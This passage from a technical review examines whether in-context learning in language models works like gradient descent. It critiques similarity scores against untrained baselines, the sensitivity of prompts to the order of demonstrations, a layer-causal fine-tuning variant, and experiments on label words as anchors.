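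| Dataset | SimAOU, trained | SimAOU, trained embeddings only | SimAOU, untrained | SimAM-delta, trained | SimAM-delta, trained embeddings only | SimAM-delta, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
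| CB | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Both untrained versions match or beat the trained model's SimAOU scores on four of the five datasets. The trained model scores higher only on CB, the smallest dataset. SimAOU therefore doesn't support the whole-model claim, at least in this model.

The results for SimAM-delta are different. The trained model scores higher than both untrained versions on SST2, SST5 and Subj. The gap is wide on SST5, where the trained model scores 0.31 against 0.05 and 0.03, with standard deviations of at most 0.03. On Subj it scores 0.25 against 0.17 and 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.07 for the trained model. On SST2 it scores only 0.04 higher than the untrained one. The untrained models score slightly higher on MR, and the entirely untrained model ties with the trained one on CB.

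According to the paper's abstract, untrained models achieve "comparable" similarity scores, and according to its introduction, their scores are at least as good as those of trained models. The introduction's claim is right for SimAOU but wrong for SimAM-delta on three of the five datasets. The table omits AGNews, the dataset on which the trained model had its highest scores on both measures, 0.18 for SimAOU and 0.50 for SimAM-delta. Including AGNews might have widened the trained model's lead on attention maps or shown that untrained models score highly there too.

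The result is better described as a loss of evidence for the whole-model claim than as evidence against it. A measure that gives similar values to models with and without in-context learning cannot distinguish the two, so it can neither support nor refute the claim. Deutch and colleagues nonetheless regard the result as strong evidence against the claim. They also note that their measures assume that every layer takes its own gradient step, so the measures do not test a version of the claim in which only some layers do.

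The advantage on SimAM-delta is still unexplained. Demonstrations and fine-tuning seem to shift attention in partly similar ways because of something the model learns in pretraining. That could be gradient descent, or it could be heads that pick out words such as "delight" and "funny". Anything that teaches a model to judge sentiment might strengthen its attention to such words, and an untrained model has no heads that recognise them. Four of the six datasets involve sentiment or something similar, and the test used a single model.

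### Comparing the geometry of many queries

The scores above compare one query at a time. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) compared how a model arranges the hidden states of many queries relative to each other. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They fine-tuned each model until its accuracy was close to that of the original with five demonstrations. This avoids the weakness of the earlier comparisons, in which the fine-tuned copy had barely learned the task.

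At each layer, the researchers clustered the hidden states of the last token in every prompt. They then used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the clusters matched the subjects of the questions or the letters of the correct answers. The index is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

| Model | Match with subjects in early layers, five demonstrations | Match with answers in late layers, five demonstrations | Match with answers in late layers, fine-tuned |
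|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | Below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | Below 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.45 |

Without demonstrations, the match with subjects stayed below 0.27, and fine-tuning changed the first half of the network little. Demonstrations therefore reorganised the early layers, while fine-tuning mostly changed the late ones. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning changed the later layers most, using a different measure on four models.

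Part of the early difference may come from the prompts. Doimo and colleagues drew the demonstrations from a set with five examples per subject, so all the questions on one subject seem to have followed the same five examples, in varying order. Shared text alone would make their hidden states more alike. The prompts are a weaker explanation for the late layers, where two methods with about the same accuracy arranged the answers very differently in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The two arrangements were much closer in Llama 3 70B, and Doimo and colleagues conclude that the arrangements tend to converge as models get more accurate. A result from a small model may therefore not carry over to a large one.

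This study shows that fine-tuning a model to match a prompted model's accuracy does not reliably reproduce the prompted model's hidden states. It doesn't test the whole-model claim directly, because the fine-tuning used LoRA and many more examples than the five in a prompt.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a more common measure for comparing many hidden states at once. Put the hidden states of all queries under one condition in the rows of a matrix $H$, and those under another condition in $\tilde H$, after subtracting each matrix's mean row. Then

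$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \tilde H^\top H \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^\top H \rVert_F \; \lVert \tilde H^\top \tilde H \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) explains, CKA stays at 1 if one set of hidden states is a rotated or uniformly rescaled version of the other, while the cosine for individual queries can fall to any value. CKA is therefore useful for finding out whether two models relate the queries to each other in the same way.

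CKA is a poor test of whether demonstrations and fine-tuning make the same change. Suppose demonstrations add a fixed vector to the hidden state of every query, and fine-tuning adds the opposite vector. CKA subtracts the mean row, which removes both vectors, so it gives a score of 1, while the cosine between the update vectors would be −1. This step also removes any other change that is common to all queries of a task.

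CKA's chance level also differs between layers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that the value for randomly paired data grows with the number of dimensions a layer effectively uses, and that a "debiased" version of CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer. Someone who plots ordinary CKA by layer could mistake a change in dimension for a change in similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a correction that works for any similarity score. The correction shuffles the pairing between the two sets many times to estimate the scores that chance produces, then rescales the original score so that anything below a chosen threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1.

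Shuffling breaks the link between the two versions of each query, so it tests whether their similarity exceeds that of mismatched queries. This helps with questions about geometry. It doesn't show whether pretraining contributed to the similarity, so it can't replace a comparison with an untrained model.

### Baselines, ceilings and repeated runs

Research on weight changes also needs a baseline that keeps everything except the learning. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that, by one common count, the change from fine-tuning a model used 97% of the available directions. The difference between two random initialisations of the same model used 99.6%, so the 97% figure alone does not show an effect of learning.

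For in-context learning, an untrained model is one such baseline, and a prompt containing useless text is another. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) used a "context placebo", which changed the prompt without improving performance on the task. The placebo still moved the hidden states a long way, with a large shift common to all queries and considerable variation beyond it. A similarity study could do the same by replacing the demonstrations with unrelated text of the same length and recomputing SimAOU. If the score barely changed, the cosine would be reflecting the effect of a longer prompt.

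A similarity score should also be judged against a realistic ceiling, because even two good ways of adapting a model may not agree closely. The same paper measured the cosine between the shifts produced in one layer by three methods of adapting a prompt. The methods were GEPA, which searches for better wording, prompt tuning, which trains extra input vectors, and prefix tuning, which trains extra keys and values. The cosine was 0.327 for GEPA and prompt tuning, 0.238 for prefix and prompt tuning, and 0.011 for GEPA and prefix tuning. Deutch and colleagues compared the attention changes from their two kinds of fine-tuning and got a cosine of only about 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets. Given these figures, a similarity of 0.2 between in-context learning and fine-tuning might be about as high as one could expect.

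The most direct ceiling is the score that two copies fine-tuned on the same demonstrations get against each other. With a baseline and a ceiling in hand, an experimenter can report

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

Suppose the score is 0.10 and the untrained model gets 0.09. If two fine-tuned copies agree at 0.30, the score is about 5% of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. If they agree at only 0.12, it is a third of the way. None of the published scores comes with enough information to tell which case applies.

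Repeated runs matter because the scores vary between sets of demonstrations. Dai and colleagues chose the best of seven sets for each dataset by in-context accuracy, so each of their results comes from one unusually good set. In the replication by Deutch and colleagues, SimAOU for the trained model on SST5 was 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and SimAM-delta for the model with trained embeddings on CB was 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Three seeds can reveal spreads of this size but are too few to measure small differences within them. Averaging over layers can also mislead, since SimAM-delta fell steadily from layer 18 on in the same replication.

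Cosine similarity measures only the direction of an update, so a fine-tuning change that points the right way but is a hundred times too small has a cosine of 1 and almost no effect on the answers. A study should therefore report the ratio of the two lengths beside every cosine. Better still, it can insert the update into the model and measure the effect. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes such a design for 18 models. It computes the average change that demonstrations make to the hidden state over 40 queries, then runs the model with only that average change and with the average change removed. It does the same with a LoRA trained on the same 160 answers, and uses a random vector of the same length as a control. Adding the fine-tuning change to a zero-shot run and comparing its effect with that of the change from demonstrations would test whether the two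 updates do the same thing, which a cosine of 0.2 cannot show. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published SimAOU or SimAM-delta for a newer model with an untrained baseline, a ceiling and this kind of intervention.

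## Reordering the demonstrations

Shuffling the demonstrations tests the gradient descent account using only the models' answers. The experimenter puts the same demonstrations in the prompt in several orders and records how much the answer to a query changes. The experimenter then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on the demonstrations in each order and records how much the copies' answers differ. If in-context learning is gradient descent, reordering should have the same effect on the answers in both cases.

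### Equivalent methods react to order in the same way

Shen and colleagues derived this test from their definition of equivalence. Write $M_{\Theta_0}$ for the original model and $M_{\Theta_S}$ for the model after an algorithm has updated it on the demonstrations $S_1, \dots, S_N$. For every query $x$, the definition requires

$$M_{\Theta_0}(S_1 \circ S_2 \circ \dots \circ S_N \circ x) = M_{\Theta_S}(x)$$

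The circles join the pieces of text into one prompt, and each side is an output distribution. Now take two orders of the same demonstrations, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$. The equation holds for both, so subtracting one from the other gives

$$M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_A \circ x) - M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_B \circ x) = M_{\Theta_{\sigma_A}}(x) - M_{\Theta_{\sigma_B}}(x)$$

The paper proves that if an algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning, reordering the demonstrations must change the outputs of both by the same amount on every query.

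For full-batch gradient descent, the right-hand side is zero, because averaging over all the examples gives the same weights in every order, apart from rounding. The left-hand side is not zero in a GPT-type model, because the model processes each demonstration with access only to the ones before it.

No experiment could confirm exact equality, but the argument also applies to approximate matches. Suppose a prompted model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 with one order and 0.5 with another. A copy trained with full-batch gradient descent gives the same probability for both orders. The closest it can get to both values is 0.7, which is off by 0.2 each time. The prompted model's sensitivity to order therefore sets a minimum error for every method that ignores order, whatever its learning rate or number of steps.

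Shen and colleagues extend the theorem to the sub-model claim, where the algorithm changes only the weights of the small model. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction adds up the errors on all the demonstrations in a single step, so their order cannot affect the result. Akyürek and colleagues' construction processes them one at a time, so order can affect the result, though Shen and colleagues note that it is unclear which order a real model would use.

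### How much order matters in a prompt

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, measured how the order of demonstrations affects accuracy in GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. They took four SST-2 reviews, two positive and two negative, and tried all 24 orders. Some orders gave an accuracy of over 85%, while others were close to the 50% of random guessing. Two prompts with accuracies of 85% and 50% must disagree on at least 35% of the queries, so any single full-batch copy must disagree with one of them on at least 17%.

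Larger models were often less sensitive to order, but on Subj even models with billions of parameters remained sensitive. Adding demonstrations raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the spread in accuracy between orders. Most of the bad orders made the model predict one label far too often. Correcting the label probabilities for this bias improved accuracy considerably, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

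Studies of newer models found smaller effects. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, using ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. When the order changed, accuracy varied with an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points when the demonstrations themselves changed. GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order (2.3 points) than to the choice of demonstrations (2.0 points). These standard deviations aren't directly comparable with the gap between the best and worst orders in the 2021 study.

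The size of the effect also depends on the task. In *OptiSeq* (2025), accuracy varied by about 17 points between orders of three demonstrations for text classification, and by about 12 points for generating sequences of API calls. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), which tested classification and linear regression, the standard deviation between orders was only about 11% of the mean loss. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that order mattered little on classification tasks with many demonstrations, but mattered more on reasoning tasks as the number of demonstrations grew. The demonstrations for the reasoning tasks included worked solutions, and the two kinds of task were tested on different 14-billion-parameter Qwen models.

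None of these studies compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same shuffled examples. Their results still make full-batch gradient descent implausible as a general account of in-context learning, because it predicts that order has no effect on any task.

### Why a language model is sensitive to order

In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the effect of order to the rule that a token can use only earlier tokens. GPT-type models follow this rule throughout the prompt, while prefix models, such as Google's Flan-T5, let every input token attend to every other and apply the rule only to the answer.

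For each query, Xiang and colleagues put ten demonstrations in 20 different orders and took a majority vote among the answers. The table gives the share of correctly answered queries, by majority vote, that the model got wrong with at least one of the orders:

| Model | Type | SST-5 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | Prefix | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Prefix | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Flan-UL2 | Prefix | 10.1% | 9.8% |
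| Llama 2 chat 7B | GPT-type | 55.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | GPT-type | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | GPT-type | 44.9% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | GPT-type | 54.1% | 18.3% |

They also moved one demonstration from the front of the prompt towards the back and compared the model's representation of one of its tokens at each position. In Flan-T5-XL, the similarity between the representations at any two positions was typically above 0.90. In Llama 2 chat 7B, it fell as low as 0.553, and the representation at the front differed most from the rest.

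The two groups of models differ in their training as well as their attention rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention rule. Flan-T5-XXL's very low figure on SST-5 also came with a majority-vote accuracy of 36.4%, the worst in the table. But the groups' results differ on both datasets, and the attention rule explanation fits how the models work.

If it is right, strong order sensitivity is a side effect of the architecture, and models can use demonstrations without being very sensitive to their order. Changing how a GPT-type model processes the prompt can also remove its order sensitivity. *Batch-ICL* (2024) processes the demonstrations in a batch, combines what Dai and colleagues would call their meta-gradients, and applies the result to a zero-shot run. This method is a close in-context counterpart of full-batch gradient descent. Across various tasks, it was more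 accurate than ordinary prompting averaged over all orders, so ordinary prompting clearly does something else.

### The shuffling experiment on LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues ran the comparison on LLaMA-7B with eight demonstrations from AGNews, using ten random orders out of the 40,320 possible. They fine-tuned with gradient descent, SGD and Adam, using the same learning rates and 200 passes as in their other experiments, and checked the fine-tuned copies every 20 passes. They also tried batches of one, two and four examples. For each method, they computed the standard deviation of each token's output probability across the ten orders and combined these over the whole vocabulary into one score.

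In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than all three kinds of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned copies became less sensitive as training went on. The same happened when Shen and colleagues trained only the parts of the model that represented the sub-model. In-context learning was also more sensitive than fine-tuning in Qwen-7B and GPT-J. They published the scores only as plots, so the exact differences can't be determined.

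Full-batch gradient descent has to score zero, so its mismatch with the prompted model was certain in advance. SGD and Adam could have matched the model, so their failure to do so is more informative.

But the score depends on how confident a model is, as well as on how much reordering affects it. Suppose a model is choosing between two labels, and reordering raises the correct label's logit by 1 relative to the other's. If the logits were tied, the probability of the correct label goes from 0.50 to 0.73. If the correct label was already ahead by 5, its probability goes from 0.993 to 0.998, a change about 55 times smaller. Two hundred passes over eight examples can easily make a model overconfident, and then its probabilities would barely move even if the order of training still mattered. Measuring the spread of the logits as well would show how much of the difference comes from confidence.

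### Gradient descent one example at a time

Deutch and colleagues replied that taking the examples one after another, as Dai and colleagues did in their single pass, removes the objection about order. Dai and colleagues counted the shared order as a similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent, because in both, later examples cannot affect how the model handled earlier ones. But they did not test whether shuffling the demonstrations affects both methods in the same way.

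A one-weight model shows how the result of SGD depends on the order of the examples. The model is $y = wx$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, so each step changes the weight by $-\eta\, x(wx - y)$. The weight starts at $w = 0$, the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, and the training examples are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$.

If $(1, 1)$ comes first, the gradient is $1 \times (0 - 1) = -1$ and the weight moves to 0.1. The gradient on $(2, 0)$ is then $2 \times (0.2 - 0) = 0.4$, and the weight drops to 0.06. If $(2, 0)$ comes first, the model already predicts 0 correctly, so the weight stays at 0, and the step on $(1, 1)$ takes it to 0.1. A full-batch step averages the gradients $-1$ and $0$, so the weight moves to 0.05 in either order.

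With a learning rate of 0.01, the two orders end at 0.0096 and 0.0100. In general, the weight ends at $\eta(1 - 4\eta)$ or at $\eta$, so the gap is

$$\eta - \eta(1 - 4\eta) = 4\eta^2$$

Dividing the learning rate $\eta$ by 10 divides the gap by 100. Roughly the same holds for any smooth model when the steps are small, because the first step changes the gradient of the second example by an amount proportional to $\eta$, and the second step multiplies this change by $\eta$ again.

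The size of the order effect therefore depends largely on the learning rate. An experimenter can often find a learning rate that makes SGD as sensitive to order as in-context learning, or choose a smaller one to produce a mismatch. The rates that Dai and colleagues selected for their smaller model differ by a factor of up to 1,250. Because the formula squares the learning rate, the predicted order effects differ by a factor of up to about 1.6 million, though large steps in a real network won't follow the formula closely.

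### One pass or two hundred

The number of passes matters too. These are the results for the one-weight model:

| Learning rate | Passes | Weight, (1, 1) first | Weight, (2, 0) first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0600 | 0.1000 | 0.0400 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0096 | 0.0100 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.0772 | 0.0804 | 0.0032 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.1935 | 0.2016 | 0.0081 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.1304 | 0.2174 | 0.0870 |

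Ten passes at a learning rate of 0.01 move the weight about as far as one pass at 0.1, but the gap between the results of different orders is 12 times smaller. Many small steps that alternate between the examples come close to following the average gradient, which doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

Shen and colleagues trained in this way. Their highest learning rate was 0.0005, and the earliest checkpoint they compared came after 20 passes. On the same dataset, Dai and colleagues made a single pass at a rate of 0.2, 400 times higher. The rates aren't directly comparable because the models and losses differed, but the copies' low sensitivity to order is about what one would expect from many small steps. It is weak evidence of what Dai and colleagues' recipe would have done.

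The drop in sensitivity during training also has an ordinary explanation. In the table, the gap persists after 200 passes because no single weight fits both examples. If we replace $(2, 0)$ with $(2, 2)$, then $w = 1$ fits both. A step on $(1, 1)$ now multiplies the remaining error $1 - w$ by $1 - \eta$, and a step on $(2, 2)$ multiplies it by $1 - 4\eta$. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the gap is zero. A model with 7 billion weights can fit eight labelled news items at once. Order can still matter early in its training, but the gradients shrink as the errors do, so the order of later steps has little effect.

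The experiment therefore rules out full-batch gradient descent and is evidence against SGD and Adam run for many passes at low learning rates. It does not rule out a single pass of SGD with large steps, the version that Dai and colleagues defended.

### Do the same orders help both methods?

Shen and colleagues compared how much the outputs vary with order, but their theorem also requires that, for every query, changing the order has the same effect on in-context learning as on the fine-tuned copy. An order that helps in-context learning must therefore help the fine-tuned copy too. In the one-weight model, SGD ends with a higher weight when $(1, 1)$ comes last, at every learning rate. If a prompted model gave lower predictions with that order, no learning rate could make SGD match it, because the learning rate changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

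As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this sharper test. It could go as follows:

1. Choose four demonstrations with balanced labels, and use all 24 orders.
2. For each order, run the prompted model on a few hundred queries and record its score for the correct label relative to the others.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy on the demonstrations in that order, with one step per example, and record the same scores without the prompt.
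4. For each query and each method, subtract the average over the 24 orders.
5. Correlate what remains between the two methods, and repeat with other sets of demonstrations and at least two learning rates.

Subtracting the average removes what the methods share regardless of order, such as general accuracy and easy queries. The correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the order effects, so a low learning rate can't reduce it just by shrinking them. With five sets of demonstrations, the test needs 120 fine-tuning runs per learning rate, but each run has only four steps.

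A positive correlation could still come from a shared bias towards the last label. In the one-weight model, the last example pulls the weight towards its own answer. Prompted models can have a similar bias. Gao and Gao found that Qwen3-4B has heads that counteract the most recent label, and that removing them left the model biased towards that label. A method that gave more weight to recent labels would therefore agree with SGD about many orders without following a gradient.

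The experimenter can control for this by comparing orders with the same sequence of labels. Two positive and two negative reviews can form six label sequences, each with four orders that differ only in which positive review and which negative review comes first. Agreement within these groups of four has to come from the content of the reviews.

Comparing different models would make the test even stronger. Lu and colleagues found that one order gave GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) an accuracy of 88.7% but gave GPT2-Large (0.8 billion) only 51.6%. Between the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the orders was 0.05, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. If each model does gradient descent on its own weights, as the whole-model claim holds, a fine-tuned copy of GPT2-XL should predict which orders suit the prompted GPT2-XL better than a fine-tuned copy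 of GPT2-Large does. A general bias towards recent labels would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

The effects of order seem stable enough to measure. Li, Wang and colleagues used one set of queries to choose the best of 128 orders. In classification, that order reached 99% of the accuracy of the best order for a separate set of test queries. But a good order for one set of math problems was no better than average on another, and in *OptiSeq* the best order differed between individual queries, so it is safer to compute the correlation for each query and dataset before averaging. Like the similarity scores, the correlation needs a ceiling, which here is the agreement between copies trained at two different learning rates.

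## Tracing information from layer to layer

A gradient descent account must also explain how the information for each update reaches the layer that needs it. In a forward pass, layer 5 can use only what layers 1 to 4 have produced. When fine-tuning updates layer 5, the gradient comes from the error in the model's final answer and passes back through every layer above. Deutch and colleagues call the restriction on the forward pass "layer causality" and consider the mismatch a core problem for the claim that in-context learning is fine-tuning of the model itself.

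### What the gradient needs from above

Take a network with two layers, each with a single weight, that predicts $y = w_2 w_1 x$. For the squared error, the gradient with respect to the first weight is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{J}}{\partial w_1} = 2\,(w_2 w_1 x - y)\,w_2\,x$$

The demonstration is again $x = 2$, $y = 6$, and $w_1 = 1$. If $w_2 = 1$, the network predicts 2 and the gradient is $-16$, so $w_1$ should rise. If $w_2 = -1$, the network predicts $-2$ and the gradient is 32, so $w_1$ should fall. The first layer's input and output are both 2 in either case, so nothing it has computed shows whether to raise or lower $w_1$.

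Ordinary training uses a separate backward pass to carry information from the output down to the bottom layers. A prompted model has no backward pass, and attention connects tokens only within a layer, so the top layers' results for one demonstration can't reach the bottom layers for the next one. The bottom layers can receive those results only if the model writes text before it answers, since they read that text as new tokens, but in the tests in this debate the model answers immediately.

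### Gradient descent without the backward pass

Deutch and colleagues proposed a variant, layer-causal gradient descent, that removes this mismatch and changes as little else as possible. It works as follows:

1. Feed in a demonstration and take each layer's attention output at the current token.
2. Treat every layer as if it were the last. Apply the model's final normalisation and its output matrix to the layer's result, which gives one next-token prediction per layer.
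3. Compute the loss of each prediction against the token that actually comes next.
4. Use each layer's loss to update that layer's key and value matrices only.
5. Move on to the next token, starting from the updated weights.

In symbols, with $X^\ell$ for the inputs to layer $\ell$ and $q_i^\ell$ for the query vector of token $i$,

$$\hat h_i^\ell = \mathrm{Attn}\big(W_V\,\mathrm{SG}(X^\ell),\; W_K\,\mathrm{SG}(X^\ell),\; \mathrm{SG}(q_i^\ell)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{CE}\big(U(\hat h_i^\ell),\, e_{i+1}\big)$$

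Here $U$ is the normalisation and output matrix (both kept fixed), CE is the cross-entropy loss, and $e_{i+1}$ is the next token. SG ("stop gradient") passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the error signal from reaching the layer below. Reading a prediction off a middle layer makes some sense because earlier research found that a language model cut short there often still predicts the next token fairly well.

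Suppose a three-layer model has reached "Sentiment:" and the next token is "positive". Decoding the output of each layer in turn gives "positive" probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, so the losses are 2.30, 1.20 and 0.22. Ordinary fine-tuning backpropagates only the final loss, 0.22, through all three layers. The layer-causal variant trains the first layer only on 2.30, the second only on 1.20 and the third only on 0.22.

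This procedure uses only information available at each layer, but a forward pass may still be unable to carry it out. Deutch and colleagues acknowledge that a single attention layer can't plausibly compute the derivative of the softmax, which they kept for simplicity. The updates are also sequential, one for every token in the demonstrations, and each starts from the weights the last one left. A single attention layer would have to do them all in one step.

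### What the change bought

Deutch and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter model in both ways and compared each fine-tuned copy with the prompted model. They used the earlier similarity scores for attention outputs (SimAOU) and attention maps (SimAM-delta and raw SimAM).

| Measure | Ordinary, six datasets | Layer-causal, six datasets | Ordinary, AGNews | Layer-causal, AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
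| SimAOU | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| SimAOU with scaled vectors | 0.187 | 0.279 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| SimAM-delta | 0.267 | 0.336 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Raw SimAM | 0.435 | 0.283 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The layer-causal copy did better on average on the two measures that Deutch and colleagues trust, but worse on AGNews on both. They write in the table's caption that the copy has the higher SimAOU on every task, which is true only of the older version of SimAOU with scaled vectors, which they had shown to be misleading. They mention the AGNews exception in the main text.

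The drop in raw SimAM is large. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the same model scored 0.338 on this measure before any fine-tuning, so the layer-causal copy's attention was less like the prompted model's than the untouched model's was. Raw SimAM falls when a copy moves too far, so a copy that overshoots should have a higher SimAM-delta but a lower raw SimAM.

The layer-causal procedure likely overshoots because its gradients are too large for the learning rates used. On Subj, they were so much larger than the ordinary gradients that Deutch and colleagues had to plot them on a logarithmic scale. Early layers predict the next token poorly, so their individual losses are large. Both procedures used the learning rates that Dai and colleagues had selected for ordinary fine-tuning, and the rate for AGNews was the highest. Because the weights change after every token, one large step also alters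 the steps that follow. A fairer comparison would choose the learning rates so that both copies move the attention outputs equally far.

The results by layer give the argument some support. On SimAOU, the layer-causal copy was ahead at every layer except the first, the third and the last. The two procedures differ least at the last layer, because there are no later layers for the error signal to come through, so a tie there would be natural. On SimAM-delta, the layer-causal copy led in the first half of the network (apart from layer 9), where ordinary gradient descent depends most on later layers. But ordinary gradient descent was well ahead from layer 12 to layer 17, which layer causality doesn't explain, and both scores fell together from layer 18 on.

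The variant's updates have a cosine of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with those of ordinary gradient descent, so it also can't serve as an approximation that takes less compute, which was one reason for trying it. Any resemblance between the layer-causal copy and the prompted model is therefore largely different from the ordinary copy's, and a better score for the variant is not evidence for the whole-model claim as Dai and colleagues stated it.

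The comparison with untrained models is incomplete because Deutch and colleagues fine-tuned those models only by ordinary gradient descent. Against these earlier baselines, the layer-causal copy of the trained model scored clearly higher on SimAM-delta. On SimAOU, it scored below the model with only trained embeddings on MR (0.21 against 0.24) and Subj (0.18 against 0.20). If layer-causal training raises an untrained model's scores by as much as it raises the trained model's, then the gain comes from the procedure and has nothing to do with in-context learning. Testing this would take little compute, as the entire project took the equivalent of 12 hours on one older graphics processor.

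Deutch and colleagues share many of these doubts. They could not rule out secondary effects, such as the larger gradients, and suspect that some were at work. They add that the scores stay low under both procedures, probably because of problems in the whole-model claim itself. They write in the abstract that the variant improves similarity "significantly", but in the conclusion they report "mixed results", which fits the table better.

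### How much the argument rules out

The two-weight network also shows a weakness in the argument from layer causality. The direction of the first layer's update depends on $w_2$, which is the same for every prompt. Pretraining could therefore store a copy of $w_2$ in the first layer, which could then compute its own gradient from $x$ and $y$. A forward pass carries no information from upper layers to lower ones, but a lower layer with a good enough copy of the upper layers wouldn't need it.

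To compute its exact gradient in a single pass, layer 5 of a real 32-layer model would have to reproduce, within its own attention and feed-forward steps, everything the 27 later layers do with its output. This is not feasible, so the argument rules out the exact backpropagated gradient in a single pass, and with it the literal form of the whole-model claim. The early layers could still approximate the gradient crudely if they learned during pretraining roughly which changes tend to help the later ones. This approximation would respect layer causality and might point in about the right direction.

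One could test for this shortcut by altering a model's upper layers, for instance by fine-tuning them on an unrelated task. This will change how ordinary fine-tuning affects layer 5, but not how the demonstrations affect it, because layer 5's activations don't depend on the layers above. If the early layers hold an approximation of the original gradient, the demonstrations' effect should match fine-tuning under the original upper layers better than fine-tuning under the altered ones.

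The argument does not affect the sub-model claim, because each layer in the linear construction of von Oswald and colleagues uses only the output of the layer below. The small model can even be a transformer. Panigrahi and colleagues showed in 2023 how a transformer can run a smaller transformer's backward pass inside its own forward pass. Deutch and colleagues cite this result but know of no indication that it happens in real-world models. The equivalent weight changes in *Learning without training* also respect layer causality, since each depends only on its own block's input. This is one more reason to distinguish them from the changes that fine-tuning makes.

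### What the label words carry

Researchers have also traced directly which layers move information out of the demonstrations, without assuming anything about gradient descent. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J on four classification datasets, with one demonstration per class. Their coauthor Damai Dai also led the paper behind the whole-model claim.

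Wang and colleagues estimated how much each attention weight mattered by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. In the early layers, the important connections ran from the text of a demonstration to its label word. In the deep layers, they ran from the label words to the end of the query, where the model gives its answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that the label words first collect information about the demonstrations and later pass it on.

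The first experiment cut the label words off from all earlier tokens, in either the first five layers or the last five, and measured how often the answer stayed the same. Cutting them off in the first five layers changed the answers considerably, but doing so in the last five had little effect, as did cutting off randomly chosen other words. The second experiment tested whether the attention from the end of the query to a label word predicted the model's choice of that label. The AUC-ROC, which is 0.5 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one, came close to 0.8 in the deep layers.

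They also threw the demonstrations away and kept only the hidden states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Sentiment:", computed in advance. The percentages are averages over the four datasets:

| What the model keeps | GPT2-XL, same label as full prompt | GPT2-XL, accuracy | GPT-J, same label as full prompt | GPT-J, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 100 | 51.9 | 100 | 56.8 |
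| Hidden states of label and formatting words | 79.5 | 45.0 | 89.1 | 55.6 |
| Hidden states of formatting and random words | 49.0 | 40.0 | 49.0 | 31.5 |
| Best of 20 random sets | 57.5 | 41.7 | 71.1 | 52.3 |
| Text of label and formatting words only | 51.1 | 38.8 | 53.5 | 40.8 |

The hidden states of the label words clearly carry more than the words' own meaning, since the plain text of the words does much worse. However, the models were weak. GPT2-XL got 15.4% on EmoContext, which has four emotion labels, while random guessing would get about 25%. With GPT-J, a well-chosen set of random words was also nearly as accurate as the label words.

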